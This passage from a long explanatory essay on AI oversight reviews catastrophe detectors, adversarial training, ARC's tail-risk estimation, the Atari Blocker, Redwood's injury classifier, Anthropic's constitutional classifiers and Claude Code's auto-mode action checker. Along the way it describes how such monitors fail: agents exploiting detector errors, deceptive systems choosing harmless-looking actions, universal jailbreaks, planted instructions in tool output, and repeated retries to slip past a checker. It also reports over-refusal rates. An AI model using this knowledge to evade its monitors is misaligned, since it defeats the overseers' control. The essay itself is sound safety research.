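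The hope behind adversarial training is that the real world won't cause a catastrophe if the adversary can't. But if the adversary had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a catastrophe in each game, it would fail in 1,000 games in a row about 90 percent of the time, and the agent would be deployed with the flaw. Christiano thought adversarial training had serious problems and wouldn't work on its own, but he hoped to combine it with other techniques.

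### Who can serve as the oracle

A person can serve as the oracle for a weak AI system, but Christiano warned from the start that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. He concluded that the judge should generally be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The team would also need an adequate solution to informed oversight.

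This is a large concession, because the catastrophe oracle now needs informed oversight, which was the most demanding part of amplification and reward modeling. The oracle's task is still easier in one respect, since it never has to rank acceptable outputs.

The oracle also needs only the facts that bear on catastrophe, but nobody can list those facts in advance. In the earlier example of the file that was the only copy of a company's accounts, the overseer needed just one fact, but it could have been anything the agent knew. To catch every such case, an overseer must be able to access all of the agent's knowledge, as an informed evaluator must.

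The demand on the overseer therefore remains weaker when the transcript itself shows the harm. The transcript records the car's speed, the residential street and the pedestrian, so an analyst can recognize the catastrophe without knowing what the car's software has learned. When only the agent knows why an action is dangerous, most of this advantage disappears, though the overseer still only has to answer yes or no.

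A cautious oracle could label everything it doesn't understand as catastrophic. This would lower its miss rate but leave the agent fewer policies to choose from. If the oracle flagged every unfamiliar maneuver by a car, for example, the safest policy might be not to drive at all. The second measure of performance would count these false alarms as lost reward.

According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, an October 2026 news report, Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. They would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems, which carries additional risks. An oracle made up of people and AI systems would then be only as trustworthy as those AI systems.

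### Judging the decision as well as the outcome

Christiano calls a transcript catastrophic if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that we have a right to expect it to cope with them. The plausibility condition stops the adversary from winning with absurd scenarios, such as a pedestrian who materializes a meter in front of a car.

He also assumes that at least some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments, a reader objected that this can't be true if the environment may do anything a computer could simulate and the oracle judges only outcomes. In one possible environment, a dam breaks on the third day no matter what the agent does. If the oracle counts every broken dam as a catastrophe, every policy fails and the agent has nothing to learn.

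The reader saw two possible solutions. One is to limit what the environment can do. The other is to have the oracle judge the agent's action as well as the outcome, which the reader thought would probably mean asking whether the action was *knowably* going to cause something bad. Another commenter replied that Christiano had already adopted the second solution, because his oracle sees actions as well as observations and his first condition requires a bad decision.

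I think that reply is right about the text, but the repair makes the oracle's job harder.

An overseer who judged only outcomes could watch for a broken dam, but an oracle that judges decisions has to determine what the agent knew, or could have known, when it opened the gates. A broken dam would reflect a catastrophic decision if the agent had seen a flood forecast, but bad luck if no forecast existed.

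### Low-stakes decisions

The other half of Christiano's split covers situations in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This excludes situations in which the system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

Developers in this setting don't have to foresee difficult situations or run an exponential search for them, because the system can learn from those that arise. It may behave badly for a while when it encounters something new, but developers can train it on what happened, and it adapts before the damage adds up.

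Christiano makes this precise with three quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions the system makes.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can matter. To measure it, suppose the system gives output *y* at decision *t* and then behaves as an aligned system would forever after, and call the expected value of this *Uₜ(y)*. The difference between *Uₜ(y)* and *Uₜ(y′)* is never more than *ρ* for any two outputs.
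- *k* is the retraining delay. By the time the system makes a decision, the developers have trained it on everything up to *k* decisions earlier.

The target is a total value that falls short of an aligned system's by at most on the order of

*ρk*√*T*.

Ignoring constants, suppose *ρ* = 1 and *k* = 10. The system can lose at most *ρT*, which would happen if it got every decision as wrong as possible.

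| Decisions (*T*) | Bound on the loss (*ρk*√*T*) | Largest possible loss (*ρT*) | Bound as a share of the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The bound guarantees nothing after 100 decisions, but after a million it limits the system's loss to at most 1 percent of what was at stake, because the square root grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The bound worsens in proportion to the delay, since the system can repeat a mistake until retraining corrects it.

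Bounds of this form come from the theory of online learning, where a learner improves while it works. Mathematicians have proved them for gradient descent, the standard training method, when the error being minimized is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly, and he thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with that, but he has no proof.

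The bound is useful only if *ρ* is small. If one of the million decisions could destroy everything, *ρ* would be 1,000,000 and the bound would be 10 billion, which is 10,000 times the total value at stake. Retraining after such a decision would be too late, so the developers also need a way to handle catastrophes.

### Harm spread over many small decisions

AI systems can cause great harm even when every decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can get steadily worse without any single step looking alarming.

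A catastrophe detector doesn't help when harm builds up from many small mistakes. Suppose the detector flags any action with a value below −1,000, and an AI system schedules repairs to a city's water pipes. The system keeps postponing repairs that should go ahead, and each postponement has a value of −1. Even a perfect detector would flag none of them, but after 10,000 postponements the total is −10,000, ten times the threshold for a single action.

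The overseer could instead show the oracle the whole record of postponed repairs, since an episode can be as long as the developers like. But the oracle would then be doing the work of an evaluator who judges quality, because it would have to work out whether each repair should have gone ahead and what harm the delay caused.

An accurate evaluator would catch the whole loss, because the losses from individual decisions add up to it. The loss from decision *t* is the difference between having an aligned system take over just before that decision and having one take over just after it. Taking over just after one decision is the same as taking over just before the next, so when we add up the losses from all *T* decisions, the intermediate terms cancel. This leaves the difference between using an aligned system throughout and never using one.

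If the evaluator has a consistent bias, however, retraining on its scores preserves that bias. Suppose the bias costs 0.05 per decision, with *ρ* and *k* as before. After 10,000 decisions the loss is 500, which is within the bound of 1,000. After a million decisions it is 50,000, five times the bound of 10,000. A commenter made the similar point that the training signal, rather than the system, now has to generalize correctly to new situations.

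Since no evaluator can know *Uₜ(y)* exactly, Christiano asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one in expectation. He thinks even this probably requires "knowing what the model knows", and that the same knowledge would help against catastrophes, especially when a system behaves treacherously. To ensure everyday quality, though, the overseer needs that knowledge for nearly every decision.

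### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has since worked on the catastrophe half. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant *M* that reads a project description *x* and suggests an action *M(x)*. A catastrophe detector *C* outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

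*P*(*C*(*M(x)*) = 1)

when *x* comes from some chosen distribution of inputs *D*. This probability is the *tail risk*. If developers could estimate it, they could train the assistant to make it smaller.

The center reserves the word "catastrophe" for much worse outcomes than Christiano did in 2016. It counts the destruction of all life on Earth as a catastrophe, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. As in his original setup, the detector helps train the assistant but doesn't check every output afterwards. Checking every output could cost too much, and blocking one could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe fallback.

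The direct way to estimate the probability is to try many inputs and count the catastrophes, but this fails when they are very rare. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how looking inside the network could help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tries, whereas measuring the conditions separately would take about three million.

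The estimate is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A method that works through a network layer by layer can make this kind of mistake. It starts with a statistical summary of the inputs, uses that to summarize the first layer's activity, and continues through each layer to the output. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no value, and the second computes the same value again and checks that the two agree. They always do, but if the method's summary no longer includes how the first value was computed, the method treats the two values as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50 percent chance of agreement.

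Even a very weak detector could be useful with good estimates of the probability that it flags an output. Suppose a malicious system acts catastrophically on one input in a thousand, and the detector recognizes one such action in a million. The detector would be almost worthless as a guard, but the probability that it flags an output is one in a billion. If that probability is one in a trillion for a benign system, the two systems can still be distinguished using the estimates. If the detector has no chance of recognizing the harmful actions, the systems look the same. False alarms can also hide the difference. If harmless actions set off the detector on one input in a million, false alarms outnumber real detections a thousand to one.

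An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would also help with the penalties for forbidden actions discussed earlier, which an agent might almost never receive in training. Developers could train the agent to lower that estimate even if no catastrophe ever occurred. But the agent would then learn to exploit any errors in the estimator, just as it learns to exploit errors in a reward model, so the estimator has to stay accurate while the agent is trained against it.

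The center acknowledges it doesn't know how to build a suitable detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine the stronger system's suggestions. The weaker system would have more time to think, and it could question the stronger one about each part of its plan, run experiments to check the answers, and flag whatever it didn't understand. The center has put most of its effort into estimation instead, because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail than the search for a useful definition of catastrophe.

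### Progress on tail risk by 2026

The early experiments compared the center's methods with *importance sampling*, which favors inputs that are more likely to cause the rare event, then corrects for this by giving them less weight. An input made a thousand times more common counts a thousandth as much. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) reports errors averaged over eight kinds of text. On one small model, the best method that modeled the network's internal activity had an average error of 3.8, compared with 2.2 for the best form of importance sampling and 6.5 for a constant guess. On another, the figures were 4.9, 3.2 and 6.9.

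Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest events, importance sampling often finds none and gives an estimate of zero. The methods based on internal activity tend to overestimate rare events instead, partly because they treat quantities as independent when they are only uncorrelated. For an overseer, an underestimate means missing a real danger, and an overestimate means a false alarm.

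According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by the center's Jacob Hilton, the team then turned to theory and to simpler networks with random weights. Its guiding conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, for any type of network there should be an algorithm that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, estimates the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The algorithm may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. After a hundred harmless outputs, it could conclude nothing about the remaining inputs unless the network's structure also explained why those outputs were harmless.

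People wouldn't have to understand the explanation, which might be as long as the network and just as unreadable. The plan still requires understanding, but by an algorithm rather than a person.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) now supports the principle for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks built from successive layers. Its guarantee holds only on average over random weights, in the limit of very wide layers. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the center expects that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe.

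*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, describes the gaps in the work. The plan is to watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, and use the record to improve the estimates. The researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. They have also spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

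The same account describes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, the center's planned answer to a system clever enough to fool its detector. The method would distinguish an action that looks harmless for the usual reason from one that looks harmless for an unusual reason, such as the system choosing it because it looks harmless. Nobody has yet turned this into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. The plan also needs a function that scores how good outputs are, which a catastrophe detector can't provide. The researcher considers this function the most neglected part of the agenda.

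Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He writes that even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to fail once people can't recognize malicious behavior even when it's pointed out to them. He offers the center's work as a backup plan for that case and gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The riskier of its two main assumptions, which he considers less likely than not, is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. He thinks that if the program is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

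## Two experiments in recognizing only what is forbidden

Christiano's catastrophe oracle was only a proposal, but two teams have since built systems around a similar idea. In the first, a person watches a program learn video games and blocks only the moves that must never happen. In the second, a filter discards sentences in which a story's characters get hurt, however well written they are. Both experiments are several years old and used small models, but they are still useful because the researchers measured how often the detector missed, how often it raised a false alarm and how much human work it needed. Classifiers that guard commercial chatbots now do a similar job.

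### Learning Atari games without a catastrophe

A program that learns by trial and error usually has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a task without ever making the worst mistakes. They called an action catastrophic if the human overseer considered it unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while learning, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The researchers didn't define the category any further, so it contained whatever the overseer chose to block.

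Their method works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person watching a slowed-down version of the game decides whether it is catastrophic.
2. If it is, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The computer records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A neural network called the *Blocker* learns from this record to predict what the person would block.
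5. The Blocker replaces the person, the game returns to full speed, and the Blocker stays in place permanently.

The person never rates how well the agent plays, because the game's own score measures that. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks any above a threshold. To keep the miss rate low, the researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

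Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers picked one outcome in each of three games to treat as catastrophic. A person watched for the first 4.5 hours of training, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | The catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Moving up | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
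| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Another choice by the agent | Over 10,000 catastrophes, or 1 per 200 frames | 1 per 10,000 frames |

The researchers saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn. The blocked agents improved faster and scored much higher than agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were free to cause them. In Space Invaders, the rule also blocked a legitimate tactic, shooting a gap in a barrier and attacking through it. This didn't hurt the agent's play, since it didn't appear to use the tactic anyway.

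Agents trained with only a penalty caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, the researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old lesson while learning from new experience. An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen no longer sees what happens there, so it gradually forgets to avoid it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 30 percent. An agent protected by the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 games. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned off learning and removed the randomness from its choices. A penalty in training is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a detector in place, at least while the agent is still learning.

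### What the overseer had to understand

The overseer needed very little knowledge in these experiments, partly because the researchers chose catastrophes that are *locally avoidable*, which means a last-moment change of course prevents them. In Pong, the overseer only has to notice when the paddle is about to enter the forbidden zone and then move it up, which takes no skill at the game. Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft relies on the same property.

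If the catastrophe in Pong had been losing a point, an overseer would have had to recognize bad positions long before the point was lost, which requires knowing how to play well. By the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is often too late to save the point, because the error happened hundreds of frames earlier. The forbidden class would still be clear, since anyone can see a lost point, but detecting it in time would be much more like verification.

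Because the Pong rule was so simple, the Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by several agents it hadn't been trained with, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It could block even that agent's attempts to enter the zone because the paddle's position was always visible.

### Why Road Runner was harder

The Blocker had more to learn in Road Runner than in Pong, because the agent can lose a life in more varied situations than it can enter Pong's forbidden zone. Losing a life could also raise the agent's score. If the agent died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level. Training could therefore teach the agent to exploit any kind of death that the Blocker failed to recognize, just as it can teach an agent to exploit a reward model's errors.

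An early version of the Blocker kept the death rate low for most of the training run, but after about 16 million frames the rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. A shorter test would have made this Blocker look much safer than it was.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 they had used to train the Blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 1 per 500 frames to 1 per 10,000. Much of the problem therefore came from human labeling errors, each of which could teach the Blocker to let a death through.

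### The cost of human labor

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 16,000 seconds of the person's time, or a little over four hours.

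The middle term causes the problem. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted catastrophes that rarely from the start, the person would have needed 110 days of continuous watching to collect the same 120 examples. A detector for a safer agent therefore takes more human time to train, because the agent produces fewer examples of what the detector should catch.

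The same difficulty appeared in Space Invaders. After the person had blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and didn't go near the other two. The researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for 70 hours to get examples from all three barriers. They solved this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the researchers imagined treating every fatal fall from a ledge as a catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. The researchers concluded that their method wouldn't scale to such games or to richer environments. The method also can't work where events happen too fast for a person to step in.

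They suggested several ways to save labor, such as using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. The second idea has the same problem as the Blocker, because the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

Most robotics systems that use human intervention still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The paper's own system gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. But operators in this field intervene when a robot's exploration is unproductive as well as when it is unsafe, so they have to judge quality too.

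### A filter that looks only for injuries

The Blocker's catastrophes were visible on a screen. Five years later, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested a forbidden class that can be recognized only by understanding a text. Christiano had proposed the project. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury. The researchers treated each injury that got through as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They chose this task so that ordinary people could recognize a failure.

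The filter doesn't assess literary quality. If it rejects a sentence, the generator falls back to writing a different one, for up to 100 attempts.

The researchers started with 166,210 labeled excerpts of fan fiction, each followed by a machine-written sentence. They had favored violent passages, and about 10 percent of the added sentences contained an injury. They then used adversarial training, but had people rather than a second model search for injuries that the classifier missed. Together with automatic paraphrases, this search produced 18,910 more examples. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples so that any improvement would come from better examples rather than more of them.

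The classifier scored each new sentence for injury on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. It rejected anything above about 0.2 percent, whereas an ordinary classifier might use a threshold of 50 percent. The researchers set this threshold by asking people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, then choosing the strictest setting that had only a small effect on quality.

Raters preferred the final filtered version 49.4 percent of the time, counting ties as half, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality, even though the filter rejected 24.5 percent of harmless sentences. That false-alarm rate would be unacceptable in most settings, but it hardly matters here because a story can continue in many equally good ways. The small loss of quality is therefore due to the task as much as to the classifier, and the researchers leave open whether such a strict threshold would be acceptable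 for open-ended writing in general.

### Failure rates before and after adversarial training

The researchers tested the classifiers on 100,033 new sentences, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 sentences let through | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
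| Average time for a tester to find a failure, with software help | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without software help | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The miss rate on ordinary text was about 0.08 percent before and after. The apparent fall from 3.0 to 2.2 injuries per 100,000 is well within the margin of error, since each figure rests on only two missed sentences. The researchers needed more than 100,000 labeled sentences to find these few failures, and they still couldn't tell which classifier was safer. The Alignment Research Center's estimates of tail risk are meant to solve this problem.

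Testers did need about twice as long to find a failure after the training. That is an improvement but still far from safety, since at 26 minutes each, one tester could find about 90 failures in a 40-hour week. Most of the remaining failures were mild or only implied, although after about an hour of trying, one of the researchers found a failure in which a character unambiguously died.

It is also unclear how much more the classifier had learned about injuries in general. It became better at catching examples like those in its new training data, but its performance on ordinary text stayed the same. It may have partly learned to recognize the style of the testers' examples.

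This classifier's task required much more understanding than the Blocker's task in Pong. Stories often imply an injury without stating it, and whether a sentence reveals a *new* injury depends on what the reader already knows. The classifier could therefore fail simply because it misinterpreted the story. It had only 304 million parameters, and the researchers expected a larger model to do substantially better.

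### Constitutional classifiers for chatbots

By 2025, the AI company Anthropic was applying a similar division of labor to its chatbot, Claude. The forbidden class is answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude's ordinary training already teaches it to refuse requests for such answers, but a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around this training, sometimes works. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore added separate classifiers that look only for the forbidden content.

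The researchers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They use a language model to turn this list into many sample requests and answers, then train two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the prediction crosses a threshold. Like Schneider's monitors, it has to decide without seeing the rest, and it can't reverse a decision to stop.

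The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in the forbidden area. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. No jailbreak they reported produced answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary requests that people sent to Claude. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences was acceptable for the story filter, but a user who asks a harmless question wants that question answered.

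An improved version, which dealt only with chemical weapons, had a much lower false-alarm rate. The guarded model refused over 95 percent of 5,681 automatically generated attacks of kinds it hadn't trained on, while the unguarded model refused 14 percent. Anthropic puts the share of attacks that still succeeded at 4.4 percent. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The extra refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

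Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise would need reliable answers at many separate steps to cause a catastrophe. If they are right, a miss rate of 4.4 percent is less alarming, because one miss wouldn't be enough. In their rough model, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as their most successful tester did. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. These odds don't apply to an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak, because the same method works at every step. This is why the researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic later reported that someone had found one in its bug-bounty program.

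### The successor of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less computation. The first stage, a *linear probe*, calculates a weighted sum of signals from inside the chatbot's network. The chatbot has already computed these signals, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of conversations to the second stage, where a language model reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the scores from both stages into a final decision.

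A flag from the first stage only triggers a closer look, so a false alarm uses a little computing time rather than causing a refusal, and the designers can set the stage to flag generously. The second stage also has better evidence than a classifier that sees only the answer, because it sees the question too, and an answer's meaning can depend on the question.

The next table compares this system with two intermediate versions and with the older design, which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison. A serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

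| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees request and answer | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves money, since Anthropic estimates that it adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running a model. Its refusal rate on real traffic in December 2025 was 0.05 percent, which Anthropic describes as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 points reported in 2025. But the rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, and the new rate is about a third lower than that. Most of the 87 percent drop must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as better training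 or different thresholds.

The table also makes the evidence on missed attacks look stronger than it is. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious failure. If the system had been no better than the rebuilt older design, they would have found three or four on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding no more than one. Test conditions also changed somewhat between systems. The final system may well be the safest of the four, but one failure is too few to show by how much. These figures also aren't a miss rate in the ordinary sense, because they count successful attack methods per attempt rather than the share of harmful answers that got through.

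One finding supports Mahran's argument about independent observers. The probe reads the chatbot's internal signals instead of its text, and its judgments agreed less with a language-model classifier's than two such classifiers' judgments agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more attacks than combining two classifiers. On its own, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

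### Drawing the boundary of the forbidden class

The forbidden zone in Pong is a strip of the screen, so it is clear whether the paddle has entered it. Injury is harder to judge, and the researchers needed a careful definition to make their labelers agree. On the most natural reading, the sentence had to introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an earlier one was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, and it had to have started by the end of the sentence. Illness and death counted as injuries. The labelers also received a longer document with examples and special cases.

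Even so, two labelers disagreed about 391 of the 100,033 ordinary sentences in the test. This is only 0.39 percent of the total, but injuries were rare, and 391 is 16 percent of the number of injuries. Labelers disagreed about 10.2 percent of the examples that testers had devised to get past the classifiers.

Ziegler and colleagues also reviewed the sentences their classifiers had missed in the ordinary test. They found four distinct sentences across all the versions they trained, and considered only one clearly injurious. Whether the other three were injurious depended on how the reader interpreted the passage. When a detector misses only a couple of cases in thousands, its measured miss rate may depend more on how people settle borderline cases than on the detector itself.

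Deliberately searching for failures makes this worse. A tester trying to describe an injury that the classifier will miss has good reason to write something barely recognizable as an injury, and people disagree about such examples. The search therefore tests the definition of an injury as well as the classifier. In this project, the labelers of the test examples couldn't say that they were unsure, because a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them had removed that option.

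One way to handle doubtful cases is to forbid them too. When labelers marked a training example "Unsure", the researchers treated it as an injury, and the very low threshold had a similar effect. This is Schneider's advice to enforce a stricter rule than the one you care about. It works for stories because nobody needs any particular sentence.

Recognizing only what is forbidden works less well for chemistry, where useful knowledge is close to forbidden knowledge. Anthropic wants Claude to help with a college student's chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly. Sharma and colleagues therefore list both what is restricted and what is permitted. The restricted list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes common medications, the properties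 of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. They found the permitted list essential for avoiding needless refusals and expanded it substantially when they improved on the prototype. The breadth of the forbidden class also seems to matter. A version of the improved system that covered all four kinds of weapon had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74 percent on ordinary traffic, several times the increase that the chemical-weapons version caused.

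The systems also learned the boundary in different ways. The Blocker learned only from examples of what a person had blocked. The injury classifier also learned from examples alone, although the people who labeled them had a written definition. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the injury project, treats it as a test of whether an AI system can learn the limits of a human category from examples. With a constitution, developers write the rules first and generate the examples from them, so they can revise the rules and train again when they find a mistake. The classifier still has to work out the finer distinctions, and Cunningham and colleagues list better ways of teaching it the intended boundary as future work.

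Chemistry also requires some checking of whether outputs are correct. A story can describe an injury even if it is badly written, but instructions for a weapon are dangerous largely because they are correct and detailed. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, Sharma and colleagues had to measure how much of the useful information in an unguarded model's answer the attacker had obtained. They report difficulty separating harmless knowledge from usable instructions when grading this way. The classifier can avoid the problem by flagging everything that looks like such instructions, including instructions that would never work. This takes less knowledge than grading does, as long as false alarms on legitimate chemistry remain rare enough for users to accept.

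## Permission checks on coding agents

Constitutional classifiers check what a chatbot writes, but a coding agent also takes actions. It is a language model that can edit files, run commands and contact other machines from a programmer's computer, often for hours at a time. A single command can delete a database and leave no trace in the finished code.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve every command and every file change. *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Users who tired of the requests could switch them off. In March 2026 Anthropic added *auto mode*, in which a second language model checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and gives its error rates. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*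 (2026), new interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

### What the checker reads and what it blocks

Auto mode allows many actions without sending them to the checker. These are edits to files inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. The checker examines the rest, including web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and most commands to the operating system.

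Edits inside the project are exempt, so the checker doesn't assess most of the code the agent writes. Anthropic leaves flaws such as slow or incorrect functions to the programmer, who can review the edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.

When the checker examines an action, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the results because they can include text from files and web pages where an attacker has planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the checker did worse when it received this material. A version without the user's messages had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked things that users had plainly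 asked for.

As a result, the checker sometimes lacks a fact it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The checker can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Mahran's argument implies that the checker has to give both cases the same verdict. Anthropic wants it to block actions on targets that the agent has guessed.

Anthropic has since given the checker more information about circumstances that can make a routine-looking command dangerous. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it now receives information on whether code is going to a public or private place and whether a command could discard work the user hasn't yet recorded in version control.

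The checker starts with more than 20 rules about what to block, in four groups:

- **Destroying data or sending it out**, such as mass-deleting cloud storage.
- **Weakening security**, such as turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Trusting things without good reason**, such as running code from an outside source or searching for usable passwords.
- **Skipping review or affecting other people**, such as changing a live system or a job that the agent didn't create.

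Users can add rules and name the services they trust. A short list of exceptions covers harmless actions that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing software the project already lists as necessary. Anthropic later changed the rules so that the checker should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

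### What happens after a flag

The checker works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before making a final decision.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue, so it usually needs one extra attempt after a false alarm. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user, or shuts the agent down if no user is present.

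The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for a harmful action to pass. If an agent proposed three harmful actions and each had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43 percent (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts at the same thing are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

### Comparing an action with the user's request

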